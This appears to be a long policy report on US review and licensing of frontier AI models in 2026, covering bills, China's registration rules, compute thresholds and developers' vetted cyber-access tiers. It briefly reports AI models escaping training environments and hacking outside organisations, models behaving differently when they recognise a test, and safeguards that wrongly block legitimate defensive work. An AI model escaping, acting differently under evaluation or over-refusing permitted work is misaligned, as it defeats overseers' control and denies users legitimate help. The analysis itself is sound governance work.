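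The public can't judge the review by its results either. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials told CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to pause its public reports on models while they implemented the order. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) found in November that the centre, by then called CAISSI, was not publishing its research.

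### The argument that it is a licence in fact

Before 12 June, a developer that refused a government request might have expected worse relations with officials and perhaps a lost contract. Since then, developers have known that Commerce can take a product away from every customer in an evening, without a hearing or a published threshold. Even if a second order is unlikely, losing a flagship model for weeks would cost far more than delaying its launch for a few days. A sensible company will therefore usually accept the delay, and if every sensible company does so, developers are in effect waiting for permission.

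The left-leaning Center for American Progress argues that these steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post by the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached the same conclusion on the day OpenAI announced its limited preview. Its author had called the order a de facto licensing regime when Trump signed it, and took the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as proof.

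The Anthropic case supports this argument. Commerce restricted Fable 5 even though the company had reportedly cooperated with testing and won approval for the model. According to Sacks, the company's mistake was to refuse a later request. The lesson for other developers is that refusing a request is dangerous, whether or not they have taken part in the testing.

A developer that completes the review is in one respect worse off than a licence holder. A licence holder has written permission, and a well-designed law limits the grounds for revoking it. The review gives the developer nothing comparable, and under section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government.

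The Center for American Progress also worries about favouritism. It imagines officials secretly giving one political party early access to a model before an election, or holding back one company's model while letting a competitor release its own because the president's family has invested in it. It offers no evidence that either has happened, but without published criteria or a list of partners, outsiders would struggle to detect such favouritism.

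### The argument that it is voluntary

No statute requires developers to submit models for review. An article in Just Security, written before the Commerce letter, argued that the administration could not lawfully impose a permitting system without an existing statute or a new one from Congress, and that courts would immediately block any attempt that lacked a plausible basis. Commerce then relied on export law, which the Harvard Law Review essay describes as a strained fit, and withdrew its order before any court ruled. A developer with a launch date next week may not be able to wait for a court to enforce the legal limits on the government.

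Companies also had reasons to cooperate before anyone threatened them. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in early May, about a month before the executive order, to let the government test their models (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). Government testers may find dangerous abilities that a company has missed, and the government is a large customer whose goodwill is worth having. According to IAPP, a White House spokeswoman described the order to the New York Times as a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry". Companies can also limit releases without official pressure, as Anthropic did in April, before the order, when it gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners.

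Taking part is therefore weak evidence of coercion. The delay to GPT-5.6 is better evidence, because Altman said publicly that OpenAI had wanted to do something else. But a company may do a government an unwelcome favour even if it doesn't expect to be punished for refusing. The Center for American Progress says it is "certain" that OpenAI took note of what had happened to Anthropic. It very likely did, but that doesn't show how much the threat affected OpenAI's decision.

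The length of the review doesn't settle whether it is a licence, because a company may need permission even if it gets it within a day. Supporters of the voluntary reading can also point out that the review is short. Thirty days is a third of what the earlier draft proposed, and OpenAI got its green light in less than two weeks. The length of the delay does matter a good deal to a company's costs.

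### What would settle the question

The clearest evidence would come from a developer that refused to cooperate. The claim that the review is a licence in practice would be much weaker if a company knowingly withheld a covered model from review, or launched one over the government's objection, without consequences. If Commerce responded with another letter, few people would still call the review voluntary. Anthropic's refusal in June is the nearest case so far, but it concerned a model already on sale and a particular way around its safeguards. Other evidence is also needed because, if the threat of consequences works, developers won't refuse.

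The messages between officials and OpenAI in June would show whether anyone mentioned export controls, and whether OpenAI believed it could launch without an answer. Congress may be able to get them. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November and appear eager to conduct oversight, according to Lau and colleagues.

The answer also depends partly on the terms of the framework. If participants must wait until testing is complete, the review would be something like a licence by contract for the companies that join. If a developer can release its model after 30 days whatever the government has found, the review would be much closer to notification.

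Finally, a record of dates would show whether developers wait for the government's answer before launching. It would list the planned launch, the submission, the answer and the actual launch for each covered model. If developers often launched on schedule without an answer, the review would be voluntary in practice as well as on paper. So far, the timetable is partly known for only one model, GPT-5.6. OpenAI appears to have waited for permission to launch it broadly, so the government's request worked like a release licence in that case. But the request came during the dispute with Anthropic and before the framework was complete, so it is a poor guide to how the review has worked since August.

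### Applying under a secret threshold

A small company about to publish the weights of a model that writes very good code can't tell whether the model is covered. Even if it has tested the model's hacking ability, it can't compare its results with the government's unpublished threshold. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts this threshold with the European Union's AI Act, whose criteria for classifying AI systems are public.

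The order allows the company to ask the government whether its model is covered. But the company has not read the framework, so it doesn't know what it would have to hand over or how officials would protect its trade secrets. Semafor noted that companies outside the briefing could face a complicated choice about whether to opt in. If the company doesn't ask, it may not learn that the NSA considers the model covered until after it has published the weights, when it can no longer recall them.

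A cautious company might submit every model it builds, including many that the government has no interest in. It might also weaken a model's coding ability to stay under a limit it can only guess at, and needlessly lose useful features. The limit can also change, because the NSA has to keep the benchmark up to date, so a company told that last year's model was not covered can infer little about this year's.

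Large laboratories have a milder version of the same problem. A critic quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* points out that most of their staff lack security clearances. The engineers who design a model's safeguards may therefore be told that the model is covered but not which abilities put it over the threshold, even though they most need to restrict those abilities.

It makes sense to keep the test questions secret, because developers could train a model to do badly on questions they had seen, and a foreign government could learn which weaknesses the NSA knows about. The case for hiding the threshold is weaker, since a rough public measure, such as the screen Tech Policy Press suggested, could warn developers without revealing the tests. There seems to be no security reason to hide the procedure. The White House could publish which office to contact, how it protects a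 company's secrets and what happens after 30 days, while keeping the benchmark classified.

Secrecy also makes mistakes hard to correct. Officials may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", but the order doesn't require them to explain a decision or provide a way to appeal. A developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model may have to dispute a score it hasn't seen.

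## How could a law license the release of frontier models?

A licensing statute would have to state who decides, on what evidence and by when, and the unpublished White House framework leaves all three unclear. Members of Congress have proposed several ways to test models before release, OpenAI has proposed its own, and China already requires providers to register before they launch. The designs differ most in what happens if the authority objects to a model or doesn't reply.

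| | American AI Security Act | Cantwell's framework | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | OpenAI's blueprint | China's registration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | New or substantially modified "covered foundation models" | "Covered models", in an outline about catastrophic harm | Training with more than 10^26 operations | The most capable models | Public services that could sway opinion |
| Evidence | The model, with training, safety and deployment information | Independent audit against federal standards | Whatever the Energy Department requests | Government evaluation | Security assessment and test results |
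| Decision-maker | NSA | Auditor | Energy Department tests, developer decides | Developer | Cyberspace Administration of China |
| Deadline | 30 days, plus 30 | Still to settle | None for each model | A period fixed by statute | None in the 2023 rules |
| Conditions | Carrying out NSA recommendations | Continued testing, incident reports | Cooperation with the tests | Publishing the findings and the response | Content controls |
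| Result of silence | Release | No release | Release, if the developer has cooperated | Release | No release |

The American bills will lapse if they have not become law by 3 January 2027, when the present Congress ends. Sponsors can reintroduce them in the new Congress.

### The American AI Security Act

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, the New York Republican behind the Remote Access Security Act, introduced this bill on 10 November 2026. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* gives an earlier date because Gottheimer had announced the bill in September.

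The Commerce Department would write the regulations, in coordination with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials. A developer would have to give the NSA access to the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans, according to MeriTalk. The agency could spend up to 60 days checking for cyber and weapons risks. The developer could generally deploy the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, unless the government missed that deadline.

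A "recommendation" in this bill is therefore closer to a licence condition than to advice, and the bill's strength depends on what the NSA may recommend. Suppose the NSA finds that a model gives real help with a biological weapon, and the agency knows of no safeguard that would reliably prevent this. If the agency may recommend that the developer withhold the model, it can refuse release. If it may recommend only changes, the developer could make them all and release a model that the agency still considers dangerous.

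The rule about substantial modifications raises a similar difficulty. When Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5 in June, it changed what users could get from the product but not the underlying model. If that counts as a substantial modification, a developer that finds a flaw in its safeguards might have to wait up to 60 days to deploy a fix. If it doesn't count, a developer could pass the review with strict filters and loosen them a week later. Commerce could solve much of this by letting developers tighten safeguards immediately and requiring review only when they relax them.

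Gottheimer argues that review should be mandatory because some companies would not volunteer. In June, he acknowledged in *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* that "good actors" had worked with the government after Anthropic announced Mythos, but said that nobody could count on this always being the norm. In August, he cited incidents in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026) in which OpenAI and Anthropic models had escaped their training environments and hacked outside organisations. Those incidents are a good argument for binding rules but a weaker one for this bill, because they happened during the companies' own work on the models, which a review before release doesn't cover. A law to address them would have to cover training and internal use, as Smith's proposal would.

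The House sent the bill to its Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees, which have a few weeks left to act on it. Gottheimer told a Washington audience on 17 November that he hoped to get good AI legislation through the House in the next Congress, and suggested starting with national security and critical infrastructure. He also said outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review.

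### An audit before release

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, would rely much more on outside testers. She published six principles on 7 October. The committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards body within the Commerce Department, write safety standards for systems that could cause catastrophic harm. It also proposes that no developer release a covered model until an independent audit has confirmed that the model meets those standards. The standards would address the weapons and cyber risks in Gottheimer's bill, as well as loss of human control, automated self-improvement and agents that escape from test environments.

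Developers would have to give qualified testers the access they need, disclose material risks and report serious incidents, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. These duties would matter after release, when a model might show abilities that the auditor missed.

The libertarian Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* welcomes NIST's role because the agency's standards are usually voluntary, flexible and drawn up with industry. But a standard stops being voluntary once a developer must pass an audit against it to sell its product. NIST would probably also lose some flexibility. American administrative law requires an agency to give public notice, a chance to comment and a reasoned basis when it changes binding rules, as Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the think tank Institute for Security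 and Technology.

The plan would give the auditor nearly the power of a licensing office, so the choice of auditor matters a great deal. Khan, writing about similar audits in another proposal, finds that hardly any organisations are qualified to audit frontier AI, and that letting a company hire and pay its own auditor creates an obvious conflict of interest. She compares the idea with FedRAMP, a federal programme that uses private assessors to check cloud services. Private assessors make sense there because there are too many services for the government to check itself. She argues that with only about five frontier developers, government staff could probably do the work sooner and more independently.

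A shortage of auditors would also do more damage under Cantwell's plan than under a disclosure law. Cybersecurity Dive reported that an earlier House draft, the Great American AI Act, would have had CAISI certify private organisations to audit compliance with transparency rules. Late or careless audits under that draft would have left the public with late or misleading reports. Under Cantwell's plan, which requires an audit before release, such audits could delay a model's release or allow the release of a model that should have failed.

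The outline also needs a precise definition of a covered model. Crowell & Moring's *Proposed AI Governance Framework* (2026) warns health insurers that a law along these lines would require them to scrutinise AI tools in products they buy from vendors. That reading looks too broad for a provision about catastrophic harm, but a company could easily combine the provision with the outline's separate principles on consequential decisions in health care. Cantwell may soon be able to draft a more precise definition. MeriTalk noted before the election that she could return as committee chair if Democrats won the Senate, and they did.

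### Mandatory tests without a veto

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers to take part in government tests, but release would not depend on the results. The Energy Department would have 90 days from enactment to start standardised tests, some of them classified, of the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Under the bill's text, a developer could deploy a model trained with more than 10^26 operations only if it cooperated, and would be fined at least $1 million for each day of violation.

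Under the bill, a developer that hands over what the department requests may release its model even if the tests go badly. The licence therefore depends on cooperation, and the model has no standard to meet. The bill's sponsors treat testing as a way to learn, and the department would use the results to advise Congress on permanent oversight. That is sensible if nobody yet knows what a passing result should be, but officials would have no power under the bill to stop a release if an early test found something alarming. The bill has not passed, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends.

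OpenAI took a similar position in a blueprint published on 2 June 2026. Once CAISI had the staff and expertise, it would evaluate the most capable models before public release and recommend safeguards. Khan quotes the blueprint as saying that CAISI's role would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would publish the findings and its response, and could deploy without penalty if CAISI ran out of time. Khan concludes that a company that disagreed with a finding would risk its reputation, and possibly a lawsuit after a disaster, but that nobody could stop the launch.

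Eight days later Anthropic proposed something much closer to licensing. Khan describes it as a testing regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, in which the government could block a deployment that fails the tests or reverse one already made. So two leading developers agree that tests should be mandatory but disagree about whether the tester should have a veto.

Other bills are less like a licence. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish a safety framework, register with a Commerce official and undergo an annual audit, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Developers would publish a report before or when they deploy a new model, without having to wait for a reply. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was reworking the bill in November and might advance it without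 its Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow a model it considered too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

In September, senators negotiating a separate bill considered a middle course in which the Commerce Secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test its products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). They also discussed giving federal courts a role when the government wants to block a release. If officials needed a judge's order, the company could release the model unless they acted in time, but if officials could block the release themselves, the company would have to wait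 and could only challenge the decision afterwards. According to the same report, Trump considers existing powers adequate, which suggested that he would not sign new rules.

### China's registration system

Since August 2023, China's Interim Measures for generative AI services have required some providers to carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The requirement applies to services offered to the public in mainland China that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. The measures do not cover a company that develops a model without offering it to the public in China.

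Under a technical standard of February 2024, providers test a model with at least 1,000 questions drawn from a larger bank, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones. American proposals could borrow the limit on refusing harmless questions, because a regulator that measures only dangerous answers pushes developers towards filters that also block legitimate work.

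The CAC reported that 302 services had completed registration by the end of 2024, 238 of them during that year. Another 105 apps had gone through a lighter local procedure because they used a model that was already registered. The regulator publishes these totals but no regular figures for refusals or waiting times, so outsiders can't work out what share of applicants succeed or how long they usually wait. The measures set no time limit for a decision on a generative AI service.

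An authority can evidently process about 20 services a month, far more than the number of frontier models American companies release. But the CAC mostly looks for political and other forbidden content, discrimination and infringement of rights, which a provider can test for with a bank of questions. Testers need specialists and much more time to find out whether a model can break into a hospital network or help a trained biologist with a step that usually fails. The Chinese totals are therefore poor evidence of how quickly an agency could review a model for catastrophic risks.

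### Earlier designs

Proposals to license frontier models entered mainstream policy debate in 2023. That July, Anderljung and colleagues, several of them employees of AI developers, published *Frontier AI Regulation*. They proposed that governments set safety standards, require developers to register and report, and give a regulator power to enforce the standards, possibly through licences to deploy or even to train a model. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but it did not require licences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

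Many people compared such a licence to the approval of a new drug. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) found several weaknesses in the comparison. A drug is a fixed substance with a stated use, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can compare patients who take it with patients who don't. A frontier model has no single use, and its developer and customers keep changing it. Experts can't attach reliable probabilities to some of the harms, and responsibility is spread among the companies that train a model, adapt it and build products with it. Carpenter and Ezell did not rule out approval, but they wanted regulators to learn first from lighter rules and better tests. No government has adopted full drug-style approval for frontier models.

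The Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act was introduced in Congress on 19 December 2024. It would have created an AI Safety Review Office to evaluate models for national security risks, and would have prohibited the deployment of risky ones, according to AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024). The bill lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later.

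The AI Diffusion Rule came closer to working in practice. BIS published it in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Besides limiting exports of advanced chips, the rule required a licence to export the weights of any closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) trained with at least 10^26 operations. A licence exception covered companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries. For most others, BIS would refuse a licence by default. The rule did not cover published weights. It also left out closed models less powerful than the best open one, because a foreign buyer could already download something better.

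The rule licensed the transfer of weights abroad, but a developer needed no permission under it to launch a model for the American public. In covering transfers rather than use, it was much narrower than the June 2026 letter to Anthropic, which covered the use of two models by any foreign person. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. BIS therefore never built up a record of decisions on weights that could inform a later scheme.

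### Choosing the trigger

Three of these designs used the same number, 10^26, because a developer can work out its training compute in advance. For an ordinary language model the total is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. A model with one trillion parameters that learns from 17 trillion tokens needs about 10^26 operations. An inspector can check the company's sum against records from the data centre.

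A fixed compute threshold misses a growing number of dangerous models as time passes. Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that pace holds, two years after a model is trained with 10^26 operations, developers can match it with about 1.25 × 10^25, well below the threshold. Developers can also add abilities after training by giving a model better tools or more time to work on each problem. Even Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the exploit in the Amazon report.

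A compute threshold also covers harmless models. A company might spend 10^26 operations training a video generator that has no hacking or biology capabilities. If crossing the threshold leads to a short test, the company has some extra paperwork, but a full review might make it miss a whole product season.

A regulator can measure capability only after training, when a thief could already take the weights. The result also depends on the tester, since a team that spends two days on a model may miss an ability that a determined attacker would find in two months. A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Khan finds no agreed way to measure loss of control, progress towards recursive self-improvement (in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors), or even cyber and weapons capabilities. The approach is also circular in practice, because somebody has to test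 a model to find out whether the law requires a test.

A named list makes it clear which models the law covers. The June letter named two models, so Anthropic knew which ones to withdraw. But officials can list only models they already know about, which would often be too late for a release licence. A list can also treat equally capable models differently. By Anthropic's account, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found the same flaws as Fable 5, yet customers could still use GPT-5.5. And a new version with a new name may escape the law until someone updates the list. A named list is useful in an emergency but a poor basis for routine licensing.

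Some legislators would base the rules on the company's size instead. The Great American AI Act draft defined large developers as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This protects start-ups from expensive duties, but being small does not make a company's models safer. A well-funded laboratory could train a frontier model before it earned any revenue.

Regulators should probably use compute to decide which developers must report and capability to decide which must wait for a full review. They can set the compute threshold low, and lower it as methods improve, because a company covered by mistake only has to file a report and undergo a quick test. They can reserve the full review for models that do well on dangerous tasks. They would also need the power to designate a model that the compute threshold misses. The European Union's AI Act already combines these elements, although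 it does not require a licence. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, lets the developer argue otherwise, and allows the European Commission to designate other models.

### The case for licensing

Supporters of licensing argue that some harms cannot be repaired, so an authority has to decide whether to allow a model's release before the model is available. Khan argues against OpenAI's blueprint that a court can award damages after a biological weapon is released but cannot undo the release, and that an evaluator's published warning does not prevent a model's deployment. A power to suspend a model also comes too late if officials learn of the danger only from the disaster.

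Critics can reply that a delay may also cause irreversible harm. Defenders want to use the same models to find flaws before attackers do, and patients can't recover the years they spend waiting for a treatment that AI might have helped discover. A national licence also can't stop a foreign laboratory from publishing a comparable model. This reply is strong when a similar model is already available, which is why the AI Diffusion Rule exempted closed models weaker than the best open one. It is much weaker for a model well ahead of its rivals, because even a few months' delay would let software companies repair flaws before attackers had the same tool. Irreversible harm is also a better argument for strictly controlling published weights than for strictly controlling API access, which a developer can withdraw.

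Supporters also argue that developers should not judge their own risks. A company keeps the revenue from an early launch, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. If the company waits, a competitor may launch first. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that the industry should slow down, but that most of his plan needed coordination among companies and governments, according to New Jersey 101.5. Disclosure rules don't fully solve this conflict of interest. Khan observes that under OpenAI's blueprint a developer would write its own safety framework, report on its own performance and decide what to redact.

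The most persuasive objection to this is that officials have a bias too. A regulator is likely to be blamed if it approves a model that later causes a disaster, but people rarely find out that they would have benefited from a model it held back, so officials have reason to ask for one more test. The developer also usually understands its model better than they do. But this is only a reason to supervise officials too. Legislators can require written reasons, set deadlines and let somebody else review a refusal, whereas they would find it hard to remove a company's interest in launching its own model.

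### The case against licensing

Opponents expect licensing to benefit the largest companies. A compliance team costs about the same whether a company has one customer or a hundred million, and Khan describes the tests and audits in OpenAI's blueprint as a "tollbooth" that a start-up reaches just as it tries to enter the frontier. The usual answer is that anyone who can afford to train a frontier model can afford to have it tested, particularly if the government pays for the test and exempts smaller models. That addresses most of the direct cost but not the delay, which can ruin a young company with one product and a few months of cash.

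Large companies might also shape the tests. Under the blueprint, CAISI would develop its methods with the developers, and Khan argues that whoever defines the benchmark defines what counts as dangerous. A company could get a test that suits its own safeguards without lobbying for a favourable law. Khan would let industry contribute but have the public body publish its methods, get independent experts to validate them and keep the final say over the text. This would help, although CAISI would still have to hire many of its experts from the same few companies.

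Another objection is that the tests are not ready. A 2022 law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents, but Khan notes that four years later officials still had not settled which incidents count. Agreeing on what makes a model too dangerous to release looks harder. A weak test may do harm, because customers and other governments will trust an officially approved model. If Congress overrides state laws before the federal tests exist, as Khan fears it would under the blueprint, the country could have less protection for several years than it has now.

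If a government waits for mature tests, developers will release models in the meantime based on their own immature tests. A licence can begin with what officials are able to check. They can inspect how a company protects its weights, or try to get past its filters, without fully understanding the model's abilities. Tests for hacking are further along than tests for loss of control, so a first law could cover hacking alone and add other risks later. The immaturity of the tests is a good reason to start with a narrow scheme and to state on each approval what the testers did not examine.

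The last major objection is the James Madison Institute's worry that officials will use their power to extract concessions. A company with a launch date has a strong incentive to grant them, and the June order against Anthropic showed how much damage officials can do to a company that refuses a request.

Supporters' best answer is that the episode took place without a licensing law. A statute could restrict officials to stated grounds and give the company the right to be given reasons and to appeal. It would also have to close off older powers, such as Commerce's power to send letters under export law. Otherwise, an official who expected to lose under the new procedure could use those instead.

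## How are the users of restricted models chosen and checked?

The bills in Congress deal mainly with whether a developer may release a model. Most do not specify who may use a version with fewer safeguards, and so far developers have largely decided that themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI both run schemes that work much like access licences, since nobody can use the restricted version without approval. But each company sets its own terms for approval and can withdraw it at its discretion.

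### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing and Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to sell to the public. The model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it. Anthropic wanted the people who maintain important software to fix such flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

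Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners besides the company itself: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits across the group.

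On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so in Project Glasswing, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The new members came from more than 15 countries, and many worked in power, water, health care or communications. Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others rely on, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also had access. Organisations had lobbied Anthropic for a place for the previous two months, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

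Since 6 October, security teams have been able to apply for access to Mythos models through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which previously covered only Opus and Sonnet models. Life scientists apply through a separate programme. The newest version, Mythos 5.2, is open to applicants in both fields, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Existing Glasswing members are moving to the highest of the security programme's three levels.

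### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI launched its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people willing to prove more about their work, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's set of cybersecurity products. It responds to a common complaint, reported in August by Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), that the safeguards on frontier models also block a lot of legitimate defensive work.

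Daybreak has two levels of trusted access. Blue is for everyday defence, such as analysing malware or responding to an attack. Red is for testing systems by attacking them with the owner's permission, and for advanced research into software flaws.

OpenAI is stricter with GPT-6 Astra, whose release it delayed in August after the model reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests. Customers can use Astra with its standard safeguards, and Blue approval alone doesn't loosen them, according to OpenAI. Astra refuses fewer hacking requests only if the customer's organisation has Red approval, which can also benefit colleagues with only Blue access. With the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, Red access must be switched on for the request itself. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, requires another approval on top of Red.

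### How one model comes in several levels

A developer can offer several levels of access without training a new model for each, as Anthropic does with its Fable and Mythos models. For each request, the developer's computers look up the account holder's permissions and apply the matching filters.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), Blue access removes the outer filters from GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model itself still refuses some tasks. OpenAI therefore trained another version, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to refuse less, and offers it only to Red users.

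OpenAI compared the versions on requests for advanced hacking work, such as getting around a login or combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with its filters and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Nearly all of the improvement on these tasks came from the extra training rather than from removing the filters. But OpenAI designed the test and filled it with advanced requests, so it is a poor guide to how much Blue access helps with ordinary defensive work.

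In one of OpenAI's examples, a user requests a program that bypasses a Mac's password store and decrypts a browser's saved cookies. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. Both professional security testers and thieves may need such a program, so the companies check the person as well as the request.

| Level | Work it opens | Who may apply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a flaw is real | Organisations and individuals |
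| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack code | Organisations, for up to 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Code review, malware analysis, incident response | Organisations and individuals |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Advanced security tests and research into flaws | Organisations |

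With levels like these, an authority could restrict access far more precisely than the Commerce Department did in June, when it restricted two whole models. An access licence could give a few named analysts one level and leave everyone else with the filtered version. It could also loosen the safeguards on a single subject. Anthropic's security programme does this for cyber, so the biology filters still apply to an approved hacker.

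Access levels also make a slow decision less of a problem, because Anthropic lets an applicant who qualifies for a lower level use it immediately while the company considers the higher one. The public may also lose little by using the filtered version. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research tasks and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%.

The whole arrangement depends on the developer keeping the weights, and on nobody finding a bypass that opens a higher level.

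### What each check can catch

Individuals who apply to Anthropic need a passport or similar photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. OpenAI requires a government ID check and a know-your-customer check, the kind banks use, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. A developer can use these checks to catch forged documents and invented names, but not to learn what a real person intends or to stop them from selling the account later. OpenAI withdrew Blue access from some individuals after it found a technical fault in its own verification, then apologised and told them to apply again.

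Organisations have to show that they exist and do security work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) asks for a business registration number and, at the higher levels, evidence that reviewers can check independently. A testing firm might show a recognised accreditation or a public credit for finding a flaw. A LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. These requirements hinder new shell companies, but they are much less effective against a patient adversary who registers a real firm, hires certified testers and waits a year, or a criminal who gets a job at a reputable firm.

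An applicant's stated purpose is the weakest evidence, because an attacker can give the same answer as a defender. Anthropic asks in-house teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but this confirmation comes from the applicant rather than the owner of the target. The stated purpose becomes more useful after approval. If a hospital says it will test its own network and then attacks a bank's, the developer has a clear reason to close the account. OpenAI's terms for organisations make giving false information a breach of contract and require customers to report any material change in what they told the company.

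Developers also look at the applicant's own security, since a thief can use an approved account without passing any of these checks. Many programs connect to a model with an API key, a long password stored in software, which works for anyone who copies it. Anthropic limits Defense Access users to keys that expire within seven days, so a stolen key works for a week at most, and it will stop accepting their keys altogether on 15 December. The two higher levels already require customers to turn keys off. Anthropic's system enforces some of these rules automatically, but for others, such as background checks on staff, the company relies on what the applicant tells it.

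OpenAI requires individuals to sign in with a physical security key. The secret inside it can't leave the device, so a criminal who tricks an analyst into typing her password still can't log in. This also makes an account harder to resell, because the seller has to hand over the key. But a seller can keep the key, log in himself and pass on other people's questions. Malicious software on an analyst's computer can also pass on questions through her account after she signs in. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also accepts connections only from approved internet addresses, which blocks a thief working from elsewhere but not one who has taken over a computer that connects from an approved address.

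That leaves monitoring as the main defence against resale and theft after login. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default, and automated systems flag suspicious use for people to review. A reviewer might notice that a small water company's account has started attacking targets in several countries. A buyer is much harder to spot if they ask the sort of question the original user would have asked, or spread an attack over many harmless-looking requests. Some customers are also exempt from data retention, so investigators have less to examine. If a victim discovers a break-in after three months, the relevant logs may be gone.

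Both companies forbid customers to share access without permission. Anthropic will consider an exception for a security firm whose own staff operate the model and give clients only finished work. It also accepts some defensive products, as long as the client can't direct the model or see its raw answers. It doesn't yet accept products that let clients write their own prompts, probably because it would know very little about the people writing them.

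Renewal mostly means that existing users must meet new conditions. OpenAI gave individuals until 1 October to get a physical key. Those who lose approval because of their account security must verify their identity again, and may not regain access. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that violates its policies. Unsuccessful applicants can try again after seven days. OpenAI's support staff can't override a verification decision or explain the checks behind it.

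Customers who have done nothing wrong can also lose access. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported that the June suspension frustrated companies across the security industry. Anthropic's seat limits pose a similar but smaller risk. If an organisation using the company's developer console gives too many people Red Team Access, all its workspaces there lose access until it is back under the limit.

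### Who is left out

Independent researchers can apply for Anthropic's lowest level and for Daybreak Blue, but not for the levels that support serious offensive testing. OpenAI said in August that approved individuals could have Red access, but it now takes Red applications only from businesses. A few individuals may have Red access as an exception. Blue doesn't loosen Astra's safeguards for independent researchers, so most of them have to use less restricted versions of other models, such as GPT-6 Sol.

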